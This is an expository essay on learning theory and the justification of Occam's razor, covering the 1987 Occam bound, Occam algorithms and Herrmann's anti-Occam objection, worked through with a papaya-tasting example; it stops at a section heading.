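# When Occam's razor is justified across many learning problems

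## What Occam's razor claims, and why one problem cannot test it

Occam's razor is the principle that, of several hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, one should prefer the simplest. It is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century philosopher, but his own advice was much narrower than the modern principle. Kelly (2005) points out in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* that Ockham advised keeping down the number of entities in one's basic picture of reality, and that he meant this for theological and metaphysical debate. Scientists now use the razor to choose among theories, statisticians to choose among curves, and designers of machine-learning programs to choose among the many rules that a program could extract from the same data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Simplicity* quotes versions from Aristotle, Aquinas, Newton and Einstein.

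The preference is old and very common. Whether it is justified is a separate question, and it is hard to answer partly because people defend quite different claims under the name "Occam's razor".

### Truth, prediction and method

The boldest version is about the world: simple hypotheses are more often true than complicated ones. Call this the truth claim. The philosopher Richard Swinburne defends it as a basic principle of reasoning, one that needs no support from experience. The statistician Harold Jeffreys put numbers on it. On his proposal a law of nature, written as a differential equation, starts out with probability 2^(−k), where k adds up the equation's order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. Karl Popper objected that this breaks the rules of probability. Every straight line is also a parabola, one whose squared term happens to be zero, so "the law is a straight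 line" cannot be more probable than "the law is a parabola". (One can repair the proposal by insisting that a parabola's squared term must not be zero.)

Kelly's objection is more basic. An indicator must be sensitive to what it indicates, but the razor points to "simple" however complicated the truth is. The statistician Shalizi (2016), in *Occam's Razor*, thinks experience flatly contradicts the hope that the truth is simple.

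A more modest version of the razor claims only that simple hypotheses predict new cases better. This can hold even where the claim about truth fails. Kelly imagines that God tells us the true theory, and it is complicated. If we must estimate its many adjustable parameters from a small dataset, our estimates will vary with chance features of the data, and a false but simpler theory may predict better. The philosopher Malcolm Forster argues that probable truth and predictive accuracy are distinct goals, and that scientists mostly care about accuracy.

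The method claim is that an inquirer does better by choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits than by following other policies. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, Shalizi asks why "choose the simplest" should lead to the truth better than "choose the theory whose statement has the fewest letter e's". Any defence of the method claim has to show that simplicity beats even silly rivals like this one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, quotes the statistician Peter Grünwald on why this differs from a claim about the world. Grünwald says a strategy cannot be true or false, only "clever" or "stupid", and he considers it clever to start with simple models when data are scarce, even if the process behind the data is highly complex.

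Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a procedure can generalise from examples, mostly addresses the prediction and method claims. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) explains that the theorist assumes nothing about the shape of the source of the data and aims for a low error rate on new cases. That goal does not require the truth to be simple, so a theorem of this kind, however strong, gives little help to Swinburne.

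### What a learning problem is

The standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) begins its mathematical analysis with an example about papayas. Someone who has never tasted a papaya arrives on a Pacific island and wants to predict from colour and softness which papayas in the market will taste good. In a learning problem like this one, an unknown source produces labelled examples (here papayas, each labelled "tasty" or "not tasty"), and a learner must use them to find a rule that labels new cases well. A rule, or hypothesis, is a function that gives a label to every possible input, including inputs nobody has seen. The papayas the newcomer has tasted are the sample, and m is their number.

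A rule's training error is the share of the sample that it mislabels. Its true error is the chance that it mislabels a new case from the same source. The learner wants a low true error but can measure only the training error.

The textbook gives an example in which training error and true error differ widely. A rule calls a papaya "tasty" if it exactly matches one that the newcomer tasted and liked, and "not tasty" otherwise. This rule memorises the sample, so its training error is zero. But if colour and softness vary continuously, exact matches never recur, and the rule calls every new papaya "not tasty". If half of all papayas are tasty, its true error is one half.

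Learning from a sample about future examples relies on the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from one unchanging source. If the newcomer learns from one farm's papayas and then shops at another's, the assumption fails. When it holds, the law of large numbers implies that the training error of any rule chosen before seeing the sample approaches the rule's true error as the sample grows. The law does not guarantee this for a rule chosen after seeing the sample, such as the memorising rule.

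The learner also needs some way to choose among rules that fit the sample equally well, and whatever makes it choose one over another is its inductive bias. A preference for simple rules is one such bias, and a preference for rules written with few letter e's is another.

### Seven yes/no questions

Suppose that the newcomer records the answers to seven yes/no questions about each papaya instead of its exact colour and softness. The possible combinations of answers, and the possible rules for labelling them, can then be counted. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues used the same setup with abstract inputs to study the biases of neural networks.

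Seven answers can combine in 2^7 = 128 ways, so there are 128 possible inputs. A rule assigns a label to each input, so there are 2^128 possible rules, about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose the newcomer learns the correct labels of 64 different inputs. (If all inputs are equally likely, this takes about 88 i.i.d. draws on average, because some inputs repeat.) The other 64 labels are still unknown, so 2^64 rules, about 1.8 × 10^19, fit every label seen so far.

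As a group, these fitting rules don't help predict the unseen labels, because for each unseen input exactly half of them say "tasty" and half say "not tasty". A learner that picks a fitting rule at random will on average get 32 of the 64 unseen inputs wrong, and when Mingard and colleagues ran such an unbiased learner, it did no better than chance. A random pick is also very unlikely to do well by luck, since only about one fitting rule in 220 billion gets at least 58 of the 64 unseen inputs right. Any success a learner has on the unseen half must therefore come from its bias and from how well that bias suits the source.

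Suppose the label matches the answer to question 1 in all 64 labelled cases. The rule "copy the answer to question 1" then has zero training error. So does a contrary rule that copies the answer on those 64 inputs and gives the opposite label on every other input. Nearly everyone would pick the copying rule and call it simpler.

### Counting bits

Learning theorists often measure how simple a rule is with a code, which assigns each rule a string of 0s and 1s called its codeword. The description length of a rule h, written |h|, is the number of bits in its codeword. The learner must fix the code before seeing the data.

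Usually the code must also be prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another. Roos gives the example {0, 10, 110, 111} in *Information-Theoretic Modeling*. Someone reading the digits one at a time always knows when a codeword has ended. The set {0, 01, 011, 0111} is not prefix-free, because 0 is the beginning of all the others.

For every prefix-free code, the sum of 2^(−|h|) over all rules h is at most 1. This is Leon Kraft's inequality. In Roos's example the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Shalev-Shwartz gives a short proof in *Introduction to Machine Learning*. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly, record the results as 0s and 1s, and stop as soon as they spell a codeword, the chance of ending on the codeword of h is 2^(−|h|), since each of its |h| digits must match. No codeword begins another, so no toss sequence can pass through one codeword on its way to a second.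 The endings are therefore mutually exclusive, and their chances add up to at most 1.

The inequality limits how many rules can have short descriptions. A rule with a codeword of k bits or fewer uses up at least 2^(−k) of the total, so at most 2^k rules can have one. With seven questions, the plainest code writes out a rule's 128 labels, so every description is 128 bits long. A code that shortens some descriptions must lengthen others, and under any code, fewer than one rule in 268 million can have a description of 100 bits or less. The Occam bound and the universal prior both rely on this scarcity. The Occam bound is an upper bound on true error that grows with the description length of the chosen rule, and the universal prior weights hypotheses by the length of the computer programs that produce them.

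Roos also states the converse, that for any list of lengths satisfying the inequality, some prefix-free code has exactly those lengths. The inequality limits how many rules can have short names, so whoever writes the code is still free to choose which rules get them.

### Why one problem settles nothing

Suppose the newcomer follows the razor and adopts the copying rule after seeing the 64 labelled inputs, and the rule then predicts the other 64 labels correctly. This one success doesn't favour the razor over the many other policies that would have chosen the same rule from this sample. "Prefer rules that mention question 1" would have chosen it, and the policy about the letter e might have too.

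Failure on one problem is just as uninformative. The remaining labels could turn out in 2^64 ways, and any policy that settles on one fitting rule matches exactly one of them, so even a foolish policy is perfect on some problem. If the labels happen to follow the contrary rule, a policy of choosing contrary rules gets every unseen input right and the razor gets every one wrong. The method claim is about a policy, meaning what a learner would do with each sample it might meet, and one problem shows only one of those choices.

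The other reason is that "simplest" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses the code. The standard illustration is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". For some future time t, an object is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" thus fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after t.

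Whether green is simpler than grue depends on which words are basic. If "green" and "blue" are basic, the definition of grue needs a clause about time. For someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before t, green otherwise), the definition of green needs one: "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise". Kelly gives a laboratory version of the example. If an instrument reports green as 0 and blue as 1, a run of green emeralds gives the learner a constant string. If the instrument is rewired to report grue and bleen instead, a constant string means emeralds that are green up to t and blue afterwards. A learner that prefers constant strings therefore predicts green emeralds after t with the first instrument and blue ones with the second, although the emeralds are the same.

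We can easily produce the same reversal with the seven questions by replacing question 1 with "do the answers to questions 1 and 7 differ?" This loses no information, because we can work out the old answer from the new one and the answer to question 7. In the old language, the rule "copy the answer to question 1" needs one question, and the rule "tasty when the answers to questions 1 and 7 differ" needs two. In the new language, the first rule needs two questions and the second needs one.

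With a code, the trick works for any rule. Starting from any prefix-free code, we can give a favourite rule, such as the contrary one, the codeword 0 and put a 1 in front of every other rule's old codeword. The new code is still prefix-free. The favourite's description is now one bit, the shortest possible, and every other rule's description is only one bit longer than before.

Inventing a short word for a long explanation doesn't seem to make it simpler, because the word still has to be defined. Yudkowsky's *Occam's Razor* gives the example of someone who shortens "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it" to "Fnord!" but must tell the listener in advance what the word stands for. Yet even if we count the length of the definition, we must write it in some language, and the choice of that language determines which rules count as simple. Sterkenburg's 2023 paper makes the general point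 that for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, one can design another language in which it is complex.

One fault of the favourite's one-bit name is that it was chosen after the sample was seen. Nobody would have thought of the contrary rule before knowing which 64 inputs the sample would contain. Sterkenburg (2026) stresses that the guarantees of learning theory are about choices made before the sample arrives, so a learner who writes the code afterwards, around a rule that already fits, gains nothing from them. Fixing the code in advance prevents this, but on a single problem, a code that someone wrote for no good reason may still give the right rule a short name by luck.

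Keeping descriptions short is harder when one code must serve many problems. If a thousand problems have a thousand different right rules, no prefix-free code can give all of them one-bit names, and by Kraft's inequality their descriptions must average more than 9.9 bits. That is still very short, but whoever designs the code must know beforehand which thousand rules to favour. If every one of the 2^128 rules is the right answer to some problem, the average cannot fall below 128 bits, and no code does better on average than writing out the whole list of labels. What can a learner expect from preferring short descriptions when one code, fixed in advance, and one policy must serve for many problems?

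## The 1987 theorem on short rules that fit the data

A learner that fixes its code in advance and then prefers short descriptions gets the same guarantee on every problem whose examples are i.i.d. The guarantee goes back to *Occam's Razor*, a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth. They proved that anyone with a fast way of finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the observations also has a way of learning, in the sense Leslie Valiant defined in 1984.

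### Valiant's definition and Pearl's doubt

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked what a machine can learn without anyone programming the answer into it, in a number of steps that a real computer could carry out. His definition is now called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". A procedure learns a hypothesis class if, for every right rule in the class, every source of inputs, and any ε and δ the user chooses, it returns with probability at least 1 − δ a rule whose true error is at most ε. The sample size and running time must also be polynomial, meaning that they grow no faster than some fixed power of 1/ε, 1/δ, the length of an input and the description length of the right rule.

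Valiant gave procedures of this kind for several classes of yes/no rules, each with its own analysis. The 1987 paper showed more generally that a procedure has the PAC guarantee if it finds a short rule that fits the data.

The recipe also has an older source, a 1978 paper by Judea Pearl on the complexity and credibility of inferred models. Pearl did not think that simple rules deserve more belief. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, quote him as saying that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". He argued that learning requires a suitably restricted hypothesis class, and that simplicity is only one convenient way to restrict it. Keinath-Esmail and Louis think that the 1987 authors knew this, and that their remarks about the razor were "decorative prose". They may be right about the authors' intentions, but the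 theorem still bears on the method claim because it concerns what a policy achieves.

### Deriving the bound

Take a single rule, chosen before the sample arrives, and suppose that its true error is greater than ε. It labels each example correctly with a chance below 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so the chance that it labels all m of them correctly is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). A rule that is wrong about a quarter of all papayas, for instance, has a chance of about one in 100 million of getting 64 random papayas right. (The simpler exponential formula gives one in 9 million, which is cruder but still safe.)

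But a learner searches through many rules and keeps one that fits the data. With 2^128 rules to choose from, many bad ones will fit by luck. Suppose the learner accepts a total chance δ of being misled. It has to divide δ among the rules, and can do so by giving each rule h the share δ × 2^(−|h|), which is larger for rules with shorter codewords. By Kraft's inequality the weights 2^(−|h|) add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ.

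Now ask how large a rule's true error must be before its chance of fitting by luck drops to its share. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ × 2^(−|h|) and solving for ε gives

ε(h) = (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

We call this the rule's limit. If a rule's true error exceeds its limit, the chance that it fits the sample is smaller than its share of δ. The chance that at least one such rule fits is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits the sample has a true error no greater than its limit.

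This result, called the Occam bound, covers every fitting rule at once, so the learner may search for a rule in any way, even by looking at the sample.

Suppose the newcomer to the island tastes 64 papayas drawn at random and sets δ = 0.05. The theorem assumes i.i.d. draws, so repeats are now allowed, and if all 128 combinations of answers are equally likely, 64 draws will include about 50 different ones. The limit on a fitting rule's error rate is 0.13 if its description is 8 bits long and 0.26 if it is 20 bits long. Each extra bit raises the limit by about 0.011, so it passes one half, the error rate of guessing by coin flip, at 42 bits and passes 1 at 89 bits. At 100 bits the limit is 1.13, which carries no information because an error rate can't exceed 1. A 100-bit rule may still predict very well, but this sample gives the newcomer no assurance that it will.

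The formula is easier to remember in terms of compression. Listing the labels of m papayas takes m bits. The limit is 0.69 times the ratio of the rule's length to the length of that list, plus a confidence term of ln(1/δ)/m, which is 0.047 here. A rule that condenses 64 labels into 8 bits has a ratio of one eighth and a low limit of about 0.13.

This derivation weights rules, whereas Blumer and his coauthors counted them in 1987. If the learner considers only K rules, it can give each the same share δ/K, and the limit becomes (ln K + ln(1/δ))/m. Consider the rules that call a papaya tasty when certain answers are yes and certain others are no. Each rule requires each of the seven answers to be yes, requires it to be no, or ignores it, so there are 3^7 = 2,187 such rules. "Copy the answer to question 1" is one of them. If any of these rules fits 64 random papayas, its limit is 0.17.

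Nothing in the proof depends on the code being sensible. A learner could give the contrary rule from the seven-question example a one-bit name before tasting anything, and the bound would hold for that code too, with a limit of 0.06 for the contrary rule. If the contrary rule is a bad one, it will almost certainly fail to fit, and the learner will have wasted its shortest codeword. So the choice of code has no effect on whether the guarantee is valid, but it decides on which problems the learner will end up with a useful limit. (It also opens the way to the objection that long rules would do just as well.)

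### Compressing the sample is enough

The learner does not have to find the shortest rule that fits. It only needs one that is short in comparison with the sample. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani's textbook chapter, also called *Occam's Razor*, turns this into a definition. An Occam algorithm takes any sample whose labels come from some right rule c, and in polynomial time it returns a rule h that fits the sample and satisfies

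|h| ≤ (n × |c|)^β × m^α,

where n is the number of answers that describe an input, |c| is the length of the shortest description of the right rule, β is a constant that is not negative, and α is a constant smaller than 1. The definition does not mention new cases at all. It concerns only how briefly the algorithm can account for the examples it has, and the theorem is what connects that to prediction.

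The condition that α be smaller than 1 matters most, because it forces the description to grow more slowly than the sample. For large samples, the rule is then shorter than the list of labels it reproduces. Storing the sample in a table does not meet this condition. With seven questions, each entry takes 8 bits, seven for the answers and one for the label, so a table of 64 papayas takes 512 bits, eight times the length of the labels alone. The limit is then 5.6.

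*Sharpening Occam's Razor*, by Li, Tromp and Vitányi, gives a sufficient sample size for an algorithm whose output is no longer than |c|^β × m^α. It is the larger of (2/ε) ln(1/δ) and ((2 ln 2) × |c|^β / ε)^(1/(1−α)). Suppose the right rule takes 20 bits (|c| = 20), with β = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If α is 0, so that the output never grows with the sample, 278 examples are enough. The bound rises to about 77,000 at α = 0.5 and 2.7 × 10^24 at α = 0.9. A learner may well succeed with fewer examples, but the guarantee has no practical use for an algorithm that barely compresses.

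The reason for this slack is that, for many kinds of rule, finding the shortest one that fits is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, the 1989 sequel by the same four authors, gives a geometric example. Each point in a set on a plane has a label, 0 or 1, and the rule must assign 1 inside certain upright rectangles and 0 everywhere else. Finding the smallest number of rectangles that covers every 1 and no 0 is NP-hard. A fast greedy method instead takes the rectangle that covers the most 1s and no 0, then the one that covers the most remaining 1s, and so on. If s rectangles are enough for p points, the greedy method uses at most s ln p + 1. For example, if five are enough for 1,000 points, it uses at most 35. That is far from the simplest answer, but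 doubling the number of points adds only three or four rectangles to the maximum, so the rule grows much more slowly than the sample.

Kearns and Vazirani apply the same trick to rules of the papaya kind, where the gain is easy to compute. Suppose the newcomer tastes 1,000 papayas and records 1,000 answers about each, and that a papaya is tasty exactly when three particular answers are yes. A simple procedure starts with every possible condition on the answers and removes each one that some tasty papaya in the sample fails. The remaining conditions form a rule that fits the sample, but many of them may be irrelevant. Since there are 3^1000 rules of this form, naming one takes about 1,585 bits, and the limit on its error rate is 1.1.

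Kearns and Vazirani then add a second stage, in which the learner greedily picks from the surviving conditions until the chosen ones rule out every bad papaya. The three true conditions would rule them all out, so the greedy method picks at most 21, though it doesn't determine whether a shorter rule exists. Eleven bits are enough to name each condition and five more to record how many there are, so the description takes at most 236 bits and the limit falls to 0.17.

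Unlike the papaya questions, rectangles on a plane can't all be given finite descriptions, because their corners can lie at any real number. The 1989 paper therefore replaces description length with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a hypothesis class can label in every possible way. Rules that assign 1 inside a single interval on a line have VC dimension 2. They can label two points in all four ways, but they can't include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. Rules with up to s intervals have VC dimension 2s. If the number of intervals is unlimited, the VC dimension is infinite, and fitting the data doesn't by itself guarantee that a rule is accurate. A learner that always uses the fewest intervals that fit does have a guarantee. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 1,100 examples suffice if the right rule has one interval, and about 5,600 if it has five.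 Blumer and colleagues present this as a case in which preferring the simplest hypothesis is provably sufficient.

Li and colleagues used the same proof to show that a smaller sample can be enough. The proof requires a code that does not depend on the sample, but nobody has to know the code, so it may depend on the right rule itself. They therefore measure the output by its Kolmogorov complexity given the right rule, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the output from the right rule. Their example is reading a DNA string of 3 billion letters from random fragments of 500 letters, which laboratories merged greedily wherever they overlapped. Spelling out the merged string takes billions of bits, but given the true string, the merged one can be described much more briefly by listing where certain fragments start and how they join. Counting this way cuts the sample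 size that the theorem requires by a factor of about seven, with no change to the laboratory's procedure.

### Whether learning requires compression

In 1989 the four authors left open whether every class that some fast procedure can learn also has an Occam algorithm. Board and Pitt showed in 1990 that it does if the class is closed under exception lists, meaning that a fast program can take any rule in the class, reverse its output on a given list of inputs, and write the result as another rule in the class. Decision trees, Boolean circuits and finite automata all have this property.

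Their construction starts with any PAC learner and a sample of, say, 10,000 examples. The learner draws its examples at random from this sample, as though the sample were the entire source, and is asked for an error of at most 1%. With high probability, it returns a rule that mislabels no more than 100 of the 10,000. Adding the mislabeled cases to the rule as exceptions makes it fit the sample perfectly. If the error demanded shrinks at a suitable rate as the sample grows, the exceptions and the learner's own rule both grow more slowly than the sample, so the combined rule compresses it.

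Li and colleagues extended the result to some classes that cannot absorb exceptions. The learner runs three times, each time with more weight on the examples it has got wrong so far, so that no example is misclassified by more than one of the three rules. A majority vote of the three therefore fits the whole sample. This works for threshold circuits, which are networks of units that each add up weighted inputs and switch on when the total is high enough.

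A gap in Board and Pitt's argument remained for more than thirty years. Their Occam algorithm takes δ as an input, and the complexity of its output can increase as δ falls. The original definition gives the algorithm only the sample and allows no such dependence. Keinath-Esmail (2023) showed how to remove the dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*. The repair also mattered for research on learning automata and decision trees, which had used the converse.

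Keinath-Esmail and Louis argue that the converse does not prove that all learning is a search for simplicity, because it shows only that an Occam algorithm exists for these classes and gives no reason to prefer that algorithm to another PAC learner. The construction supports their argument, since it compresses the data by running an ordinary learner and patching its mistakes, and that learner may have no preference for short rules.

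### The guarantee over many problems

A violation occurs when some rule fits a problem's sample but has a true error above the rule's limit. If a learner faces N problems, each has a chance of at most δ of producing a violation, so the expected number of violations is at most δN.

The result needs almost no assumptions about the problems, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. The problems may all resemble one another. An opponent may even choose each problem after seeing how the learner did on the last, as long as the new sample is drawn i.i.d. from the source the opponent picked. With 1,000 problems and δ = 0.05, the expected number of violations is at most 50. If the samples for different problems are independent, the chance of more than 70 violations is below 1 in 200. If the samples are linked, violations can cluster, but the chance of 500 or more is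 still at most 10%.

The theorem supports Occam's razor in a way that no single learning problem could. It requires i.i.d. examples within each problem and a rule that fits its sample perfectly, conditions that often fail in practice. It does not assume that simple rules are usually right or that the problems come from any particular distribution.

A guarantee this general can hold even when the learner learns nothing. Suppose the right rule in each of the 1,000 problems is a patternless list of 128 labels. With 64 examples per problem, a short rule will hardly ever fit, so the learner will almost always choose a long rule whose error limit is above 1. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the limits are hardly ever violated, even though the learner's predictions on unseen papayas are no better than guesses.

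### How many of the fits are flukes

Even when a short rule fits, the δN result does not show how many of the fitting rules are any good. A smaller example allows exact arithmetic. Suppose the newcomer has fixed 51 rules beforehand, and that they label a certain ten papayas in 51 different ways. In each problem the newcomer learns the labels of those ten papayas and checks whether any of the 51 rules fits.

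In some problems, a coin toss decides every label, on these papayas and on all later ones. The ten labels can come out in 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely ways, and 51 of those match one of the rules. The chance that some rule fits is therefore 51/1,024, or just under 5%, and that rule will be wrong about half of all new papayas. This meets the Occam guarantee at δ = 0.05, but a 52nd rule would have pushed the chance above 5%.

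Suppose that 10 of 1,000 problems follow one of the 51 rules and the other 990 have no pattern. The right rule fits in each of the 10, and about 49 of the 990 will have a rule that fits by luck. Of the roughly 59 fitting rules, about 49 are therefore worthless. If 500 of the 1,000 problems follow one of the rules instead, there are 500 genuine fits and about 25 lucky ones, so fewer than one in twenty of the fitting rules is worthless.

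The guarantee holds in both cases, since 49 and 25 are both below the permitted 50, and the policy is the same. The cases differ in the base rate, the share of problems whose right rule is on the newcomer's list. When the base rate is about 47 in 1,000, half of the fits are flukes, and at lower base rates most are. Similarly, when doctors screen for a rare disease, most positive results can be false even though the test seldom errs on a healthy person.

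The base rate is how often the right answer to a problem the learner meets has a short name in the learner's code. The theorem gives no information about it, so a learner who believes that a short rule is probably right if it fits the data has assumed something about the base rate, perhaps without noticing.

Sterkenburg warns in the 2026 paper that a guarantee before sampling that a rule's training error will probably be close to its true error does not entail that a particular selected rule with a low training error probably has a low true error. That conclusion takes another step of reasoning, and Sterkenburg names two candidates from the history of statistics. In Ronald Fisher's reasoning, either the rule is good or something exceptional has happened, and it is reasonable to rule out the exceptional. In Jerzy Neyman's, someone who always acts on such results will be wrong only a small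 fraction of the time. Sterkenburg does not try to settle the matter but accepts that guarantees of this type provide a justification.

The 51 rules show that Fisher's step can fail when Neyman's is correct. If only 10 problems in 1,000 are genuine, Fisher's step gives the wrong answer for 49 of the 59 fits, because genuine problems are even rarer than lucky fits. Neyman's step restates the δN reading, that the newcomer is misled in about 49 problems out of 1,000. But those 1,000 include the 941 problems in which no rule fitted and the newcomer had nothing to act on.

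More data soon makes up for a low base rate, unless that rate is zero. If the newcomer tests each fitting rule on ten more papayas, a worthless rule passes with a chance of one in 1,024, so the expected number of flukes falls from 49 to 0.05, while all 10 genuine rules pass. Each extra papaya halves the expected number of flukes. But if none of the 1,000 problems follows any of the 51 rules, every rule that survives is a fluke, however many papayas the newcomer tastes.

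## The objection that complicated rules get the same guarantee

The only fact about short rules that the proof of the Occam bound uses is that there are few of them. The proof divides δ, the permitted chance of being misled, among the rules, so only a few rules can have a large share. A critic can therefore ask whether the bound has anything to do with simplicity.

Fourteen rules use the answer to a single question: "tasty if the answer to question 1 is yes", "tasty if it is no", and so on for all seven questions. If the newcomer considers only these rules, and one of them fits 64 random papayas, its limit at δ = 0.05 is 0.09. The newcomer could instead make 14 complicated rules before tasting anything, each a complete table of 128 labels chosen by coin tosses. If the newcomer considers only these tables, and one of them fits the 64 papayas, its limit is also 0.09.

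Kearns and Vazirani's chapter *Occam's Razor* presents the theorem as a formal justification of the razor, "albeit in a restricted setting". The random tables are a problem for that reading of the theorem.

### Few rules, however long

Shalizi's *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* gives a more extreme example. It numbers all possible rules in alphabetical order and allows the learner only those whose number is p^(p^p) for some prime p no larger than the sample size m. There are about m/ln m such primes. A rule with a true error of q or more has at most a (1 − q)^m chance of fitting the whole sample, so the chance that any allowed rule this bad fits is at most about m(1 − q)^m / ln m. With 64 examples there are 18 allowed rules, and the chance that one of them fits despite a true error of 10% or more is at most about 2%. This chance shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

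Most of these rules are enormous. Even the prime 5 gives a serial number with 2,185 digits. Shalizi adds that a random set of rules would do as well if it were equally sparse. Judea Pearl made the same point in 1978.

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made this objection in 1999 to what he called the "second razor", the claim that when two rules have the same training error, the simpler one probably has the lower true error. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, Domingos observes that the PAC theorems apply when someone selects a small set of rules before seeing the data and one of them "by good fortune" agrees closely with the data. The theorems don't specify how to select the set.

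Domingos concluded that the number of rules a learner has searched matters more than the form of the rule it ends up with. A year later, his *Beyond Occam's Razor* proposed calculating a rule's expected error from the steps of the search that led to it. The same rule can then have different expected errors depending on how a program found it. Domingos thinks this is correct, and two versions of the method made a rule-learning program significantly more accurate. The Occam bound can also give the same rule different limits. "Copy the answer to question 1" has a limit of 0.09 for a newcomer who fixed the 14 one-question rules in advance, and 0.17 for one who fixed the 2,187 rules that require certain answers.

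### Herrmann's anti-Occam theorem

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann formalizes the objection in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) by proving a theorem closely related to the 1987 result. Interpreted in the usual way, this theorem would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor" that favours complex rules.

By definition, an Occam algorithm's output is limited in length, so the algorithm in effect chooses among the C simplest rules, where C is the number of rules that short. The proof that it learns uses only the number C. Herrmann sorts the rules by how many answers they read. Each group is finite, so it has a most complex member, and the anti-Occam algorithm chooses among the C most complex rules. If C is 256, a rule that fits 64 papayas has an error limit of 0.13 under either algorithm.

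For this to work, at least one of the C rules must fit the sample, and a learner that keeps only the most complex rules may have thrown the right one away. Herrmann argues that the Occam learner is no better off, because nobody knows beforehand whether the right rule is among the C simplest. The learner can count on finding a fitting rule only if the class has a "similarity property", meaning that even a restricted set of its rules includes one close enough to the right rule. In a conference abstract, Herrmann says that the argument for Occam's razor relies mostly on this unstated assumption.

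### The reply, and where the two sides agree

Keinath-Esmail and Louis answer that Occam algorithms need no similarity property. The 1987 definition allows the output to be as long as the right rule's length raised to a power of at least 1 and multiplied by a factor of at least 1. The limit is therefore never below the length of the right rule, which is always among the candidates.

The similarity property is also very strong if it has to protect any choice of C rules. Fewer than C rules in the whole class could then be far from the right one, since otherwise we could choose C of those. With 2^128 rules and C = 256, almost every rule would be close to the right one, and the newcomer could pick a rule at random without tasting a single papaya. (The anti-Occam theorem needs less than this, only that the C most complex rules include a close one. But that would be an odd thing to know in advance.)

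Keinath-Esmail and Louis also argue that the anti-Occam algorithm is ill-posed, because there is often no such thing as "the C most complex rules". The complexity of a rule is measured by the length of its description, and we can always lengthen a description by adding redundant clauses, so no description is the longest. Measuring each rule by its shortest description would fix this, but finding the shortest description is NP-hard for some kinds of rule, so a fast algorithm could not rely on it.

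Suppose somebody solved that problem too, and the newcomer knows that the right rule takes at least 20 bits. To be sure of including it, an anti-Occam learner has to keep every rule of 20 bits or more, which is nearly all 2^128 of them, so the limit after 64 papayas is 1.43. If the newcomer instead knows that the right rule takes *at most* 20 bits, the limit is 0.26. The gap widens quickly as the number of questions grows. With 30 questions there are about a billion possible papayas, and the anti-Occam learner would need more than seven billion examples to get the limit down to 0.1.

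In a later comment, Shalizi calls the charge of ill-posedness unfair. Herrmann's algorithms seem well defined to him, though they depend on the code, as Occam algorithms do. He is right about the seven questions, because there are finitely many rules and a fixed code can give each one exactly one codeword. The charge holds for open-ended languages such as programming languages, which have no longest description.

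In *Occam's razor justification, missing page number*, Leuenberger (2024) asked Ming Li, one of the three who sharpened the 1987 theorem, on a mailing list whether the sharper theorem was immune to Herrmann's criticism. Li was unsure what the argument was, but replied that if it favours a few "complex" rules, their Kolmogorov complexity must be low because they are few.

Li's reply is right about Shalizi's rules, since a short program can specify 61^(61^61) even though nobody could write out all its digits. The 14 random tables by themselves are different, because a typical table of coin tosses has no short program. But once the newcomer has fixed the list, a code can number the tables from 1 to 14 and so give each one a four-bit codeword. Any small set of rules that someone fixes in advance has short codewords in some code. So Li's reply saves the theorem from contradiction, but "short"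 then means little more than "on the list that the learner drew up beforehand". The critics' main point stands, because the theorem gives no reason to choose one list over another of the same size.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept this objection and agree with Herrmann that the theorem is no epistemic justification of the razor, meaning that it gives no reason to think a simple rule is more likely to be accurate. A learner can do just as well with any other small set of rules, provided that the set contains the right rule or a good approximation to it. They describe a learner who somehow knows that the right rule's code number is a certain kind of prime multiplied by a digit of the Riemann zeta function. That learner could search very few rules and would need few examples, but couldn't do this without that knowledge.

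They defend a practical use for simplicity when the learner has no such knowledge. Description length cannot go below zero, and only finitely many rules are shorter than any given length. A learner can therefore start with the shortest rules and raise the length limit step by step, and it will eventually reach the right rule. They add that any other quantity with a lower bound could serve in principle.

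This does at least defeat the policy of preferring rules with the fewest letter e's, Shalizi's example of a silly rival. We can write each of the 2^128 rules as a string of 128 digits, which contains no e's. A learner that minimises the number of e's therefore rules out nothing, and its limit is 1.43, which is useless. The random tables and the serial numbers are harder to dismiss, because they do narrow the search.

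The difference between a sensible list and a silly one shows up only over many problems. Suppose 300 of 1,000 problems follow a one-question rule. A newcomer with the list of one-question rules finds a good rule in all 300, while a newcomer with the 14 random tables finds one in practically none. The expected number of violations is at most 50 for both. If the 300 problems followed the tables instead, their results would be reversed and the theorem would still apply.

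### Simplicity as a property of a class

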